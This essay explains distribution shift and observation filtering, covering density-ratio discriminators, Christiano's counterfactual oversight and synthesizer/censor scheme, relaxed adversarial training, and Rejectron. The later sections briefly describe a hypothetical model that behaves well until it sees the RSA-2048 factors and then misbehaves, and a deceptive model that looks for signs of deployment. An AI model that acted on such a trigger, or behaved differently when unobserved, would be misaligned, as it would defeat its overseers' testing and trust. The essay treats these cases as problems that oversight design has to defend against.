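# Filtering Training Observations to Match Deployment

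## How training and deployment observations come to differ

A machine-learning system that acts on its surroundings, such as a warehouse robot or a program that answers customers' messages, learns its behaviour from examples. Its *observation* is the input it receives before it acts, such as an image, a message or a history of sensor readings. Its *policy* is the learned rule that turns each observation into an action. Developers search for a policy that does well on a collection of training observations and then use it on real tasks, which is called *deployment*. A policy can do well in training and badly in deployment because the observations differ. One response is to apply a *filter*, which rewrites, masks, drops or reweights observations until those from training and deployment look alike.

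Let p(x) be the probability of meeting observation x in training, and q(x) its probability in deployment. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the two settings, either in these probabilities or in the right response to a given x. Training minimises the average error under the training distribution. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the resulting policy may do much worse under another distribution. Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, compares the two settings to two barrels. Random draws from barrel A support statistical guarantees about later draws from A, but not about draws from a different barrel B. The draws from A may still be informative about B if the two barrels are similar enough.

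### Three kinds of shift

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of observations changes but the right response to each one stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The right response to a pedestrian in the road is still to brake, but contrast and brightness take values that were rare in training. They trace such shifts to worse weather than the designers anticipated, to sampling that left out cases too dangerous or expensive to collect, and to faults such as a blurred camera or a temperature module that reports Celsius to a system built for Fahrenheit. The temperature fault fits the definition poorly, because a reading of 30 now means a hot day instead of a freezing one, which changes the right response.

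*Label shift* is a change in how often each response is correct, while the cases that call for a given response look the same as before. The standard example, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), is a pneumonia outbreak. Pneumonia produces the same symptoms during the outbreak as before it, but more patients have the disease, so a patient with a cough is more likely to have it. Suppose that half of pneumonia patients cough and a tenth of everyone else does. The probability that a patient with a cough has pneumonia is about 5% if 1% of all patients have it, and about 56% if 20% do. A model that learned the first probability will underestimate the risk during the outbreak, and doctors who rely on it will send people with pneumonia home.

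Under *concept shift*, the right response to the same observation changes. For example, doctors have redefined sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, more than once. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction. After the change, the same patient record could lead to a different diagnosis. Filtering observations doesn't help with a pure concept shift, because the training observations already match those in deployment.

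Real shifts tend to mix the three, and Butler and colleagues think most shifts in healthcare are mixtures. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the input data differ between the two sites, which is a real difference between p and q, but reweighting the training cases to compensate barely helps. The model fails because the hospitals' monitoring devices give different readings for the same patient. The relation between the readings and sepsis has therefore changed too, and the solution is to calibrate the devices.

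Measured shifts vary in size and harm. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the patients may also have been sicker. Time alone can also make a model less accurate, though more slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on admissions from 2008–2010 on patients admitted in 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010.

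It is hard to predict which changes will show up in the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage and no shift followed, while at another hospital a change in only the number of two other blood tests did produce one.

### The discriminator and the density ratio

A *discriminator* replaces the guessing with a measurement. An engineer pools equal numbers of training and deployment observations, marks each with its origin, and trains a classifier to output D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from training. The usual score is log D(x) for a training observation and log(1 − D(x)) for a deployment observation. The expected score at any given x is then proportional to

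p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and hence the best possible output:

P(training | x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, prove this result in a few lines. Rearranging it yields the *density ratio*, which is how much more probable x is in deployment than in training:

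q(x)/p(x) = (1 − D(x)) / D(x).

A classifier output of 0.5 means that x is equally probable in training and deployment. An output of 0.1 means that x is nine times as probable in deployment, and an output of 0.01 means 99 times. The classifier can be trained on samples alone, so this method works even for photographs, whose probabilities nobody can write down. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the best discriminator as a density ratio obtained without knowing either density. Engineers can use the ratio of deployment to training probability to reweight training cases. An upper limit on this ratio also limits how much more often a mistake can occur in deployment than in training.

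When the pool holds unequal numbers of training and deployment observations, the engineer has to correct the formula's odds for the class proportions, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) notes. With nine training observations for every deployment observation, for example, a perfect match produces an output of 0.9. Unequal samples can cause trouble even after this correction. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical work in which ratios from classifiers were severely biased when the sample sizes were unequal or the distributions overlapped poorly. If deployment contains observations that training could never contain, the ratio has no finite value there, and *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) rules out that case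 by assumption before deriving the formula. Finally, the formula describes the best possible discriminator, but a weak one may output values near 0.5 for every observation even when the distributions differ.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the result for a different purpose. Their generative adversarial network, or GAN, uses a discriminator's output to train a second network, the generator, which turns random noise into synthetic samples such as images. In each round of training, the algorithm first adjusts the discriminator to correctly label a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones. It then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator becomes more likely to label generated samples as real. If both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, training settles only when the generated distribution equals the real one and the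 discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Actual networks don't meet those conditions. A generator that trains too long between updates of the discriminator can collapse, producing the same output for many different noise inputs. A GAN becomes a filter when the generator receives training observations instead of noise and the discriminator compares its output with deployment observations.

### A pharmacy assistant

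In a hypothetical case, a software pharmacy assistant receives a photograph of a medicine pack with its expiry date, along with the current date, and decides whether to dispense the pack. All of its training cases come from March 2026 and deployment begins in April, so every deployment date is later than every training date.

The correct rule is still to dispense the pack if it is in date. The two dates fully determine the answer, so this is covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, notes that the covariate shift assumption holds when the label is deterministic. A discriminator that sees today's date can separate the two sets perfectly. Its best output is 0 for every case after March, where the density ratio is infinite.

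The policy may have learned to compare today's date with the date stamped on the pack, or it may have learned to ignore today's date and dispense any pack stamped March 2026 or later. These rules agree on every training case, so the training data doesn't favour the first over the second. If somebody presents a pack stamped June 2026 in September, a policy using the first rule would refuse it, while one using the second would dispense an expired medicine. Hiding today's date would remove what distinguishes deployment from training, but it would also remove *task-relevant content*, the part of the observation that the right action depends on.

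The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly uses the date in Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* as a simple stand-in for any feature that reliably differs between training and deployment. He is more concerned about changes that learning systems cause themselves, for instance when the people who supply the training labels work each day with slightly more capable software than the day before.

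### Counterfactual oversight

Engineers could avoid the problem by drawing their training cases from deployment. Many already do this in part, by collecting new data after deployment and periodically updating the model. Christiano takes this practice to its limit in a proposal he calls counterfactual oversight, described in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* and *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*.

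For each decision, the system predicts what a human overseer would say about the case if asked, and acts on that prediction. The overseer examines only a random sample of cases, each chosen with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. This review may happen long after the action, and the verdict becomes a training label. The learner cannot predict which cases the overseer will check, so it cannot behave differently on them.

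When live cases are chosen for review at random, training and deployment observations have the same distribution, and no discriminator can do better than chance at telling them apart. A pharmacist who reviews randomly chosen cases in September sees September dates, and sooner or later sees an expired pack stamped June 2026, which exposes a policy that ignores today's date. With a review probability of 0.001%, a network of assistants that makes a million decisions a day generates only about ten reviews a day. Christiano argues for keeping the probability above zero because an overseer who never reviews anything forgets how to do it, and a weak predictor needs a regular supply of real verdicts to learn from.

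Christiano concludes that a learner which behaves well on the training data "really must behave well on test data". That holds for average behaviour, but it is less reassuring where a single error can be serious. In the million-decision network, an error that affects one decision in 10,000 would occur a hundred times a day, but reviewers would see it only about once in a thousand days. The review also happens after the decision is carried out, which is too late for a patient who has already taken the pills. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a shift. He also states a condition that is usually left implicit in supervised learning, that the system's output must not influence the label.

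The scheme depends above all on an overseer who stays available, and *Synthesizing training data* starts from the case in which the overseer can no longer do the job. Suppose the pharmacist leaves and the assistant carries on alone in a remote clinic. From the next morning, every case has a later date than the last labelled one, so the training and deployment distributions differ again. An overseer who stays but rarely reviews cases causes a milder version of the same problem, because the system then responds slowly to changes in its circumstances.

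Without live labels, developers have to train the system in advance. In Christiano's account, this procedure implicitly defines the intended behaviour as whatever the overseer would have done or approved of if the same situation had appeared in training. Many situations are extremely unlikely to have appeared there. A case dated September could hardly have appeared in training in March, and it is unclear what the overseer's answer would have meant if it had. A filter is meant to address this by making training and deployment observations resemble each other before they reach the policy.

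Filters use four basic operations. Some rewrite observations, for instance by putting later dates on training photographs. The synthesizer in Christiano's scheme does roughly this, and a discriminator called the distinguisher judges the result. Other filters mask part of each observation, as Christiano's censor does, and might blank out today's date. A third kind leaves each observation intact but drops the training cases that look least like deployment, or gives more weight to those that look most like it. A fourth kind learns features, which are quantities computed from the observation, whose distribution is the same in training and deployment, and lets the policy see only those features.

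## Christiano's scheme for synthesizing and censoring observations

Christiano wanted a system that could work for a while without an overseer watching it. In *Synthesizing training data*, a post on Arbital, he builds one in stages, adding a learned component each time the previous version fails. The post is undated, but it belongs to *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, whose index page he last edited on 2 February 2016, so it may date from around then.

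The scheme runs in days, a unit that Christiano admits is arbitrary. Each morning, people label training observations and engineers train the system on them. For the rest of the day the system acts on its own, and the mix of tasks it receives can change. The scheme still needs human work, but moves it to the morning so that nobody has to review live cases later in the day. Christiano assumes that developers will keep paying for training, which is more plausible if many deployed systems share the same training data. In the pharmacy example, a company might run the assistant in hundreds of shops while a few pharmacists at head office label cases before opening time.

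### The actor and its day tags

Christiano calls the policy the *actor*. It receives an observation and predicts the action a human would recommend. On the morning of day N, people label observations from earlier days, and the engineers tag each one "day N". During day N, the software puts the same tag on every live observation. The actor therefore predicts what the human would have recommended if the observation had occurred on an earlier day and been labelled that morning.

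The shared tag makes the two sets look more alike, but the contents of a photograph can still show which set it belongs to. A photograph taken in a pharmacy on 30 September may include a wall calendar that shows the date. All the training photographs with a 30 September tag come from earlier days, so their calendars show earlier dates. Nobody has labelled a photograph in which the calendar and the tag agree, so training doesn't determine what the actor will do with one.

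Christiano gives the example of an observation tagged 29 November in which the sun's position shows that the date is really 30 November. The actor might predict how a human would label the data on 1 December, or how a human on 29 November would label data from the following day. It might ignore the sun and treat the observation as old, or attribute the discrepancy to the weather. Christiano isn't sure which it should do.

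### The distinguisher

The simplest remedy is to detect the problem and stop. Christiano adds a *distinguisher*, his name for a discriminator, which takes a tagged observation and outputs the probability that it came from training or from deployment. Engineers train it on both kinds of observation from all previous days, each with the tag it had at the time, weighting the two kinds equally. During the day, every live observation goes to the distinguisher before it reaches the actor. If the distinguisher assigns a probability above 99% to deployment, the system aborts and warns the user that the observation is too far from the training data.

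Deployment data can later become training data, so the same photograph could appear in both sets. A distinguisher could then memorise individual photographs instead of learning how the two settings differ. Christiano proposes using each observation only once, for instance by randomly assigning each deployment observation to either the actor's future training or the distinguisher's.

The distinguisher also has to be as good as the actor at telling the two settings apart. If the actor responds to a clue that the distinguisher misses, such as the length of the shadows in a shop window, it might behave strangely on an observation that couldn't have come from training, and the system wouldn't abort. Newer data could give the actor the same advantage. On the morning of day N, the distinguisher has seen no deployment data from day N, so it can't yet compare that morning's training data with the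 day's deployment data. Christiano therefore holds the actor back by a day as well, so that on day N it uses only the training data up to the morning of day N−1.

He also suggests merging the two learners. The actor could output a special symbol, ⊥, to refuse an observation. The payoffs would reward refusal only when the actor is 99% sure that the observation came from deployment. For example, refusing could earn 1 point on a deployment observation and lose 99 points on a training observation. If P is the probability that the observation came from deployment, refusing has an expected payoff of P − 99(1 − P), which is positive only when P is above 0.99. A merged learner has the same clues available for both jobs, although it may not use them for both.

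This version refuses too much. On every earlier day, calendars in the deployment photographs matched the tag, while those in the training photographs showed earlier dates. A competent distinguisher learns this pattern, so any legible calendar triggers an abort. The pharmacy assistant receives the current date with every case, so it would never dispense anything. Christiano thinks transferring knowledge across such an unimportant change ought to be easy, but he warns that the problem has "much more pernicious cousins". Some of the most noticeable differences arise in observations made during the mornings, when one AI system helps people train another.

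### The synthesizer

If unfamiliar observations cause the problem, developers could try to produce them in advance and have people label them. On the morning of day N, the *synthesizer* generates observations tagged "day N", and its reward is the probability the distinguisher assigns to their coming from deployment. These observations then join that morning's training data for both the actor and the distinguisher. A distinguisher that can recognise synthetic observations will classify them as training data, so the synthesizer gets little reward for unrealistic ones. This setup closely resembles a GAN. If the synthesizer could sample perfectly from the day's observations, calendars would no longer trigger an abort.

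Christiano proposes setting aside some old observations as raw material for the synthesizer, so that it only has to change whatever would reveal their age. In the pharmacy, it could take an April photograph of a pack stamped June 2026 and change the current date to 30 September. A pharmacist would label the case "refuse". An assistant that had learned to dispense any pack stamped March 2026 or later would get this training case wrong. Hiding the date instead would have left that faulty rule in place.

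Christiano calls this his last principled proposal. He expects sampling from the real distribution may be quite difficult, and describes the rest of the scheme as an ad hoc way to make the synthesizer's job easier.

### The censor and the pope's message

Some observations are practically impossible to forge. Christiano imagines that the pope publishes a dated, cryptographically signed message every morning. The pope computes the signature from the text with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. The synthesizer has to produce a credible copy before the real message appears. It cannot reuse yesterday's message, because the date would be wrong. If it changes the date, the old signature no longer matches the text, and the synthesizer cannot compute a new signature without the secret key. A distinguisher that can check signatures will therefore recognise every genuine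 message as deployment data.

The *censor* deals with such cases by hiding part of the live observation before it reaches the distinguisher and the actor. In the basic version, an observation is a string of bits and the censor can replace any of them with an asterisk. Let S be the set of bits it hides and x_S the observation that remains. The censor's task is then to

minimise the number of bits in S, subject to P(training | x_S) ≥ 0.01.

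The 1% floor is equivalent to the distinguisher's 99% limit. The synthesizer may also use asterisks, and its payoff stays the same. It can take yesterday's papal message, update the date and blank out the signature. The censor blanks out the signature on the genuine message. Nobody can then check either message, so the genuine one could plausibly have come from training.

The synthesizer makes training data look more like deployment data, so the better it is, the less the censor has to remove from deployment data to make it look like training data. In the pharmacy, a synthesizer that can forge dates lets the censor leave today's date visible. If the synthesizer couldn't forge dates, the way to hide the fewest bits would probably be to blank out only the date in the photograph, which takes up very few. The assistant needs that date, but a count of hidden bits gives no extra protection to the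 bits that matter.

Likewise, if the censor removes the signature, an assistant can still summarise the pope's message just as well, but it has no evidence left for deciding whether the pope really wrote it. The censor could even replace the whole observation with asterisks. The synthesizer can easily produce a row of asterisks, so the observation would pass the distinguisher, but it would be useless to the actor.

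### Filtering with a program, and judging the result

Christiano acknowledges that hiding single bits is brittle. His general version lets the censor write a program P, which may use random numbers, and pass on both P and its output P(x). The program could extract high-level features, replace a large part of the observation with a summary, or hide something that doesn't correspond to any particular set of bits. He called this part of the proposal "completely outlandish given existing learning techniques".

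A program can preserve information that asterisks would remove. Suppose the pharmacy assistant receives prescriptions with a doctor's electronic signature, which the synthesizer cannot forge. The censor could write a program that checks the signature and replaces it with the words "signature valid". The synthesizer can attach the same program and words to an invented prescription, because the distinguisher has no access to the original. The actor still receives the only information it needs about the signature, which is whether it was valid.

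With this much freedom, the number of hidden bits no longer measures how much the censor has removed. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a simpler task, in which an agent has to stop anyone from predicting one sensitive variable from a censored representation while keeping that representation as close as possible to the original. An overseer sees the variable's values for half of a batch and tries to predict them for the other half, and the agent does better when those predictions are worse. Christiano's censor can't rely on hiding one known variable, because anything that changes from day to day might give an observation away. Closeness to the original isn't quite the right goal either, since a heavily edited observation may keep everything the task needs.

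Christiano wants the censor to leave the observation as useful as possible, which people have to judge. They can't compare each filtered observation with its original during deployment, because nobody can give feedback on live data until the next morning. Christiano therefore adds an *evaluator*. Each morning, people look at filtered observations from the synthesizer and score them from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when the filter seems to have kept more of the important information. The evaluator learns to predict these scores, and the censor tries to produce filtered observations that would score highly.

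Christiano sees two weaknesses in the scores. They have no natural scale, so it's unclear which observations deserve a score of 0.73, yet the scheme needs people to score consistently. The people scoring also may not know whether the missing content was critical or trivial. He therefore replaces scores with comparisons. The synthesizer produces two observations that could pass for different filtered versions of the same original, and a person picks the more useful one. The evaluator learns to predict that choice. The distinguisher now examines pairs too, and estimates whether the synthesizer made them or they really are two versions of one deployment observation.

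The complete scheme has five learners:

| Learner | Receives | Produces | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A filtered observation with its day tag | An action | Agreement with the human's recommendation |
| Distinguisher | Two filtered versions of an observation | The probability that they came from training | Correct identification of their origin |
| Synthesizer | Old observations as raw material | Two apparent versions of one new observation | The distinguisher's probability of deployment |
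| Censor | A live observation | A program and its output | Preference over other possible versions, if the probability of training is at least 1% |
| Evaluator | Two filtered versions of an observation | A prediction of which one a human would prefer | Agreement with the human's choice |

### Tomorrow's data, missing content and memory

Christiano's key question is whether the synthesizer can anticipate the next day's data, or whether the censor will have to remove so much that the actor can't solve the problem. He thinks the freedom to filter and to reuse old data makes the synthesizer's task "at least possibly possible".

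The scheme depends heavily on how much new observations differ from earlier ones. Suppose that a manufacturer recalls a batch of tablets at noon on 30 September. The synthesizer can't predict the batch number that morning, but it can alter old recall notices to name many different batches, and pharmacists can label the matching packs "refuse". The distinguisher has no deployment data from 30 September either, so it has no grounds for treating the real batch number as suspicious. The scheme always matches observations to what the learners can infer from previous days.

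A new kind of event is harder to handle because there is no earlier example to alter, as with the first recall notice ever issued. If deployment data has often contained novelties that the training data lacked, a good distinguisher will probably treat novelty as a sign of deployment. The censor would then have to hide the notice, and the assistant would go on dispensing the tablets. In that case, the earlier version, which aborts, would be safer. The synthesizer could also fail as GAN generators do, by producing only a narrow range of convincing observations. Ordinary cases outside that range would then have no counterpart in training, and the censor would have to remove much of their content too.

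The evaluator poses a different difficulty because people have to judge the loss of information they can't see. Comparing two versions helps when one shows what the other hides. If one photograph shows a customer's allergies and the other has a blank there, a pharmacist will see what is missing. If both hide the allergies, the pharmacist has to rely on the description of what the program removed. A blank next to the word "allergies" would be a warning, but it could stand for "none" or for "penicillin". The synthesizer may also have generated the pair without a complete original, in which case the blank doesn't conceal anything definite. People could check some of these judgments against real observations a day later to see whether the evaluator had been too lenient, but the censor could exploit the evaluator's mistakes until then.

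An agent's memory makes both synthesizing and censoring observations harder. In Christiano's model, the observation includes the current state of the system and the action includes its next state, so whatever the agent has stored about its surroundings also passes through the filter. The pharmacy assistant, for example, might keep a running record of stock. Hiding today's date in a photograph achieves little if that record shows yesterday's closing entries. The synthesizer would have to invent a plausible record to go with each photograph, and the censor would have to be able to hide parts of the real record, in effect making the assistant forget them.

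Christiano would train the agent on single observations with their stored state instead of on extended interactions. He concedes that this gives up some techniques that were essential at the time, and that it might not be practical. It's also hard to see how a person could recommend the next state if it consisted of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Christiano treats this difficulty as a useful test, because a method of building internal representations that works with this kind of synthesis would be a good candidate for what he calls act-based agents, which predict what a human would recommend for each action.

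Christiano thinks the scheme "is not very good", but good enough to suggest there is "no impossibility result", which would make the difficulty practical rather than fundamental. If the learners worked, the scheme would also clearly define the intended behaviour in an unprecedented situation as whatever people recommended for filtered observations that the distinguisher couldn't confidently tell apart from it. That improves on asking what the overseer would have said about a case that could never have appeared in training. But the post has no proof or experiment, and its informal argument depends on learners doing extraordinarily complex jobs well, so it gives a reason to keep looking for a solution but very little evidence that this one would work.

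### Synthesizing cases that trip the actor

In a postscript, Christiano considers what a very good synthesizer could add. Developers already give extra weight to training cases that a model gets wrong. A synthesizer could also produce difficult cases that nobody has encountered yet, such as an object on the boundary between two categories or a situation that depends on a user's unknown preferences. It would then have a second way to earn reward, by producing observations that the distinguisher rates as possibly coming from deployment and that the actor has trouble with.

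Problem spots are hard to define. The actor would fail on a photograph too blurred for anyone to read, but training on it would teach nothing. Christiano wants cases that are hard now but that the actor could learn to handle. Two possible tests are to ask people whether the actor seems capable of doing better, and to train it further on similar cases and see whether it improves quickly. He also wants the cases to be fairly realistic, or at least to score highly when the importance of a mistake is multiplied by the probability of the situation. By that measure, a mistake that is a thousand times as serious, in a situation a hundred times as rare, would deserve ten times the priority. People need only judge which of two mistakes is more serious or easier to fix, which again avoids the problem of a scale.

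He suggests that people and machines could look for such cases together. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes a test of this kind of collaboration, though without a distinguisher or a censor. The researchers trained a classifier to screen a text generator's output for descriptions of injuries. They gave human testers a tool to help find examples that the classifier got wrong, and trained it further on such examples. A person could write out each of these examples in full, which isn't true of every situation in which a system might fail.

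### Relaxed adversarial training

Christiano later addressed situations that nobody can write out in full. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for that behaviour. Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it submit a description of a situation, called a *pseudo-input*, instead of a complete input. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, explains the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

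Christiano's example involves RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could behave perfectly until the two primes appear in its input and misbehave from then on. Somebody may well publish the primes after deployment. An adversary can't produce that input today, but can describe it as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Like the pope's signature, the factors are easy to check and extremely hard to produce.

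A censored observation works much like a pseudo-input, since an observation with asterisks stands for every complete observation that agrees with the visible bits. In deployment, Christiano's earlier scheme puts the censor between the world and the actor, so if the censor hides the two primes, the actor never receives them. In relaxed adversarial training, the deployed model sees everything, and the developers have to establish beforehand that it would behave acceptably. This avoids losing useful information but makes verification harder. The censor can also fail, because it hides the primes only if the distinguisher recognises them as a sign of deployment. Training the distinguisher on days when nobody had factored the number would do little to teach it to recognise them.

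The adversary can't have complete freedom over its descriptions. Christiano asks that a pseudo-input on which the model misbehaves be easy to find, if one exists, and that a model still be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs. If the adversary could simply propose "an input on which the model does something terrible", no model could pass. Hubinger therefore weighs each description by multiplying the probability that the situation arises in deployment by the probability that the model would then behave unacceptably. Nobody can estimate the second probability by running the model on examples, because the examples may not exist yet. He concludes that the approach has little chance of working without transparency tools, which let an overseer examine how the model works internally.

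Hubinger also considers making the model unable to detect the shift from training to deployment. Developers could deploy it only on inputs it would consider probable in training, or train it to "forget" any difference it has learned between the two. Both ideas extend filtering from the model's observations to its beliefs. He expects a true match to be hard to achieve because it seems to require removing every detectable difference, and a deceptive model would be actively looking for one.

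Even a perfect match has limits, which Hubinger illustrates with a simple calculation. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step, in training and in deployment, and that every value of p is equally likely to begin with. After n acceptable steps in training, the probability density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The probability that m deployment steps are all acceptable is the average of pᵐ under that density, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one unacceptable action is therefore

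m / (n + m + 1).

After a million acceptable steps in training, the chance of a bad action is about 0.1% over a thousand steps of deployment and about 50% over a million. The risk of failure is considerably lower if the system fails only after several bad actions. If a single bad action would be a disaster, deployment has to be much shorter than training, a condition Hubinger considers hard to satisfy.

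Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* treats such failures separately from ordinary performance. In one version, a learner first trains on many episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty. At test time, it is measured on both its performance and its probability of causing a catastrophe. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a person, so Christiano proposes that the judge should be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the learner. In the earlier scheme, the evaluator learned only from the morning's human judgments.

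## Refusing observations unlike the training data

The first version of Christiano's system to include a distinguisher aborts whenever the distinguisher is more than 99% sure that an observation comes from deployment. The system therefore refuses many observations, but the rule limits how much more often it can fail in deployment than in training.

### What a threshold guarantees

Suppose that engineers train a discriminator on equal numbers of training and deployment observations, and that the system acts only when P(training | x) is at least 0.01. That probability equals p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so every accepted observation satisfies

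q(x)/p(x) ≤ 0.99/0.01 = 99.

Let r(x) be the probability that acting on x causes a failure. Summing over the accepted observations gives the probability that the system accepts a deployment case and then fails on it:

Σ q(x) r(x) ≤ 99 Σ p(x) r(x) ≤ 99 × the training failure rate.

A system that fails once per million cases in training can therefore fail at most 99 times per million in deployment. A threshold of 10% would reduce the multiplier from 99 to 9, but the system would refuse more observations.

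The argument needs a near-perfect discriminator. If the discriminator outputs 1% for an observation whose true probability of coming from training is 0.01%, the estimated density ratio is 99 when the true ratio is 9,999. The argument also assumes that the same observation has the same chance of harm in training and deployment, which is why r(x) appears on both sides. Concept shift breaks this assumption, and masking can too, because two situations with different risks may look identical once a filter has hidden what distinguishes them.

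Even when both premises hold, the limit counts failures per million cases received, including cases the system refuses, so the failure rate among the cases it acts on can be much higher. If the system accepts only one case in a hundred, 99 failures per million cases received could amount to almost 1% of the cases it acts on. Developers also have to establish the training failure rate. To be 95% confident that it is at most one per million, they need about three million fresh training cases without a failure.

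A drawback of the guarantee is that the pharmacy assistant refuses every case after March, because today's date distinguishes them all from the training data. Loosening the threshold from 1% to 0.01% wouldn't help. The same would happen if the date were irrelevant to the task, such as a timestamp in the corner of a photograph, because a discriminator detects any difference between training and deployment, even one that doesn't affect the right action.

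### PQ learning

Statisticians have long studied classifiers that may *abstain*, or give no answer. The pharmacy assistant isn't abstaining when it withholds a pack, because it has decided that the pack has expired. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes the usual goal as answering most cases with a low error rate among those answered. Most of this work assumes that training and deployment observations have the same distribution.

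Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop that assumption. They call their framework *PQ learning*, after the letters P and Q for the training and deployment distributions. The learner receives labelled training observations and unlabelled deployment observations. It also knows a class of possible rules, one of which gives the right label in both settings. For any two distributions, it must with high probability return a classifier that

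- accepts and misclassifies at most a fraction ε of deployment observations, and
- rejects at most a fraction ε of training observations.

It may seem odd to limit rejections on training data, since users care about deployment. But no learner can promise to reject few deployment observations. If the two sets have nothing in common, the training labels may reveal nothing about the right answers in deployment, and the only way to avoid errors is to reject everything. What can be proved is

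rejection rate in deployment ≤ rejection rate in training + TV(P, Q),

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the pharmacy it is 1, so the inequality allows the assistant to reject every case.

A second result is more useful when the distributions partly overlap. The share of deployment observations that have a density ratio of at most Λ and are rejected is at most Λ times the rejection rate in training. For example, if a classifier rejects 0.1% of training observations, at most 1% of deployment observations can be rejected despite having a ratio of 10 or less. This is the same calculation that turned one failure per million into 99.

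Abstaining wouldn't be enough without the unlabelled deployment data. Suppose a vaccine remains usable if its storage temperature stays within some unknown range. If training includes usable doses at 3°C and 7°C and spoiled doses at 1°C and 10°C, the limits must lie between 1°C and 3°C and between 7°C and 10°C, so a learner can avoid all errors by abstaining in those two gaps. But if every training dose was spoiled, the usable range could lie in any gap between the recorded temperatures, and abstaining in all of them would mean answering almost nothing. The unlabelled deployment data shows which gaps contain many new cases, so the learner can abstain in those and answer "spoiled" elsewhere.

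Looking at the deployment data also protects against repetition. A spammer who finds one image that a content filter misclassifies can send it thousands of times. Even if the image looks normal on its own, it then becomes far more common in deployment than in training, and only someone looking at the deployment data can notice this.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, *Rejectron*, looks for observations on which the training data doesn't settle the answer. It proceeds as follows:

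1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training observations.
2. Search the class for another classifier c that agrees with h on the training observations but disagrees with it as often as possible on the deployment observations not yet rejected.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, reject every observation on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that remains.

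Step 2 gives a disagreement on one training observation more weight than disagreements on the whole deployment sample combined. An ordinary learning algorithm can carry out the search if it is given n + 1 copies of each training observation with h's label and one copy of each deployment observation with the opposite of h's label, where n is the size of each sample. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

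The proof uses the fact that the correct rule f belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h misclassified more than a fraction ε of the accepted deployment sample, f would disagree with h on those cases, so step 2 would have found f or a rule that disagreed even more, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects an observation in the training sample, so it will probably reject few new ones from the same distribution.

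The number of examples needed depends on the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of observations that the class can label in every possible way. With n labelled training observations and n unlabelled deployment observations, the deployment error is at most 2ε and the training rejection rate at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10, a million observations of each kind and 95% confidence, this gives an error rate of at most 6.8% and a rejection rate of at most 3.4%. Reducing the error limit to 99 per million would take about 900 billion observations of each kind. Part of this data requirement is unavoidable. When training and deployment match, reducing the error tenfold takes roughly ten times as much data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that under arbitrary shift it can take about a hundred times as much. The threshold argument reached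 99 per million with far less data because it assumed a near-perfect discriminator and a known training failure rate.

### Which differences lead to rejection

Rejectron can ignore a date that would let a discriminator tell training observations from deployment observations with certainty, but only if the class of classifiers is suitably restricted. In the pharmacy, suppose every rule in the class compares the stamped date with today's date and allows a fixed grace period. The March cases show that the grace period is zero. All the rules that fit the training data also agree on the September cases, so Rejectron accepts every case.

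Now suppose the class contains only two rules. The first dispenses a pack if its stamped date hasn't passed, and the second dispenses any pack stamped March 2026 or later. They agree throughout March. In September they disagree about packs stamped from March to August, so Rejectron abstains on those and handles the rest. This is close to ideal, because it abstains on exactly the expired packs that the second, faulty rule could dispense.

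A third class might contain rules whose cut-off moves forwards or backwards at any speed as today's date advances. One rule that fits the March cases would by September require packs to be good for another ten years, and another would accept packs that expired ten years ago. At least one of the two disagrees with h about almost every pack, so Rejectron abstains on almost all of them.

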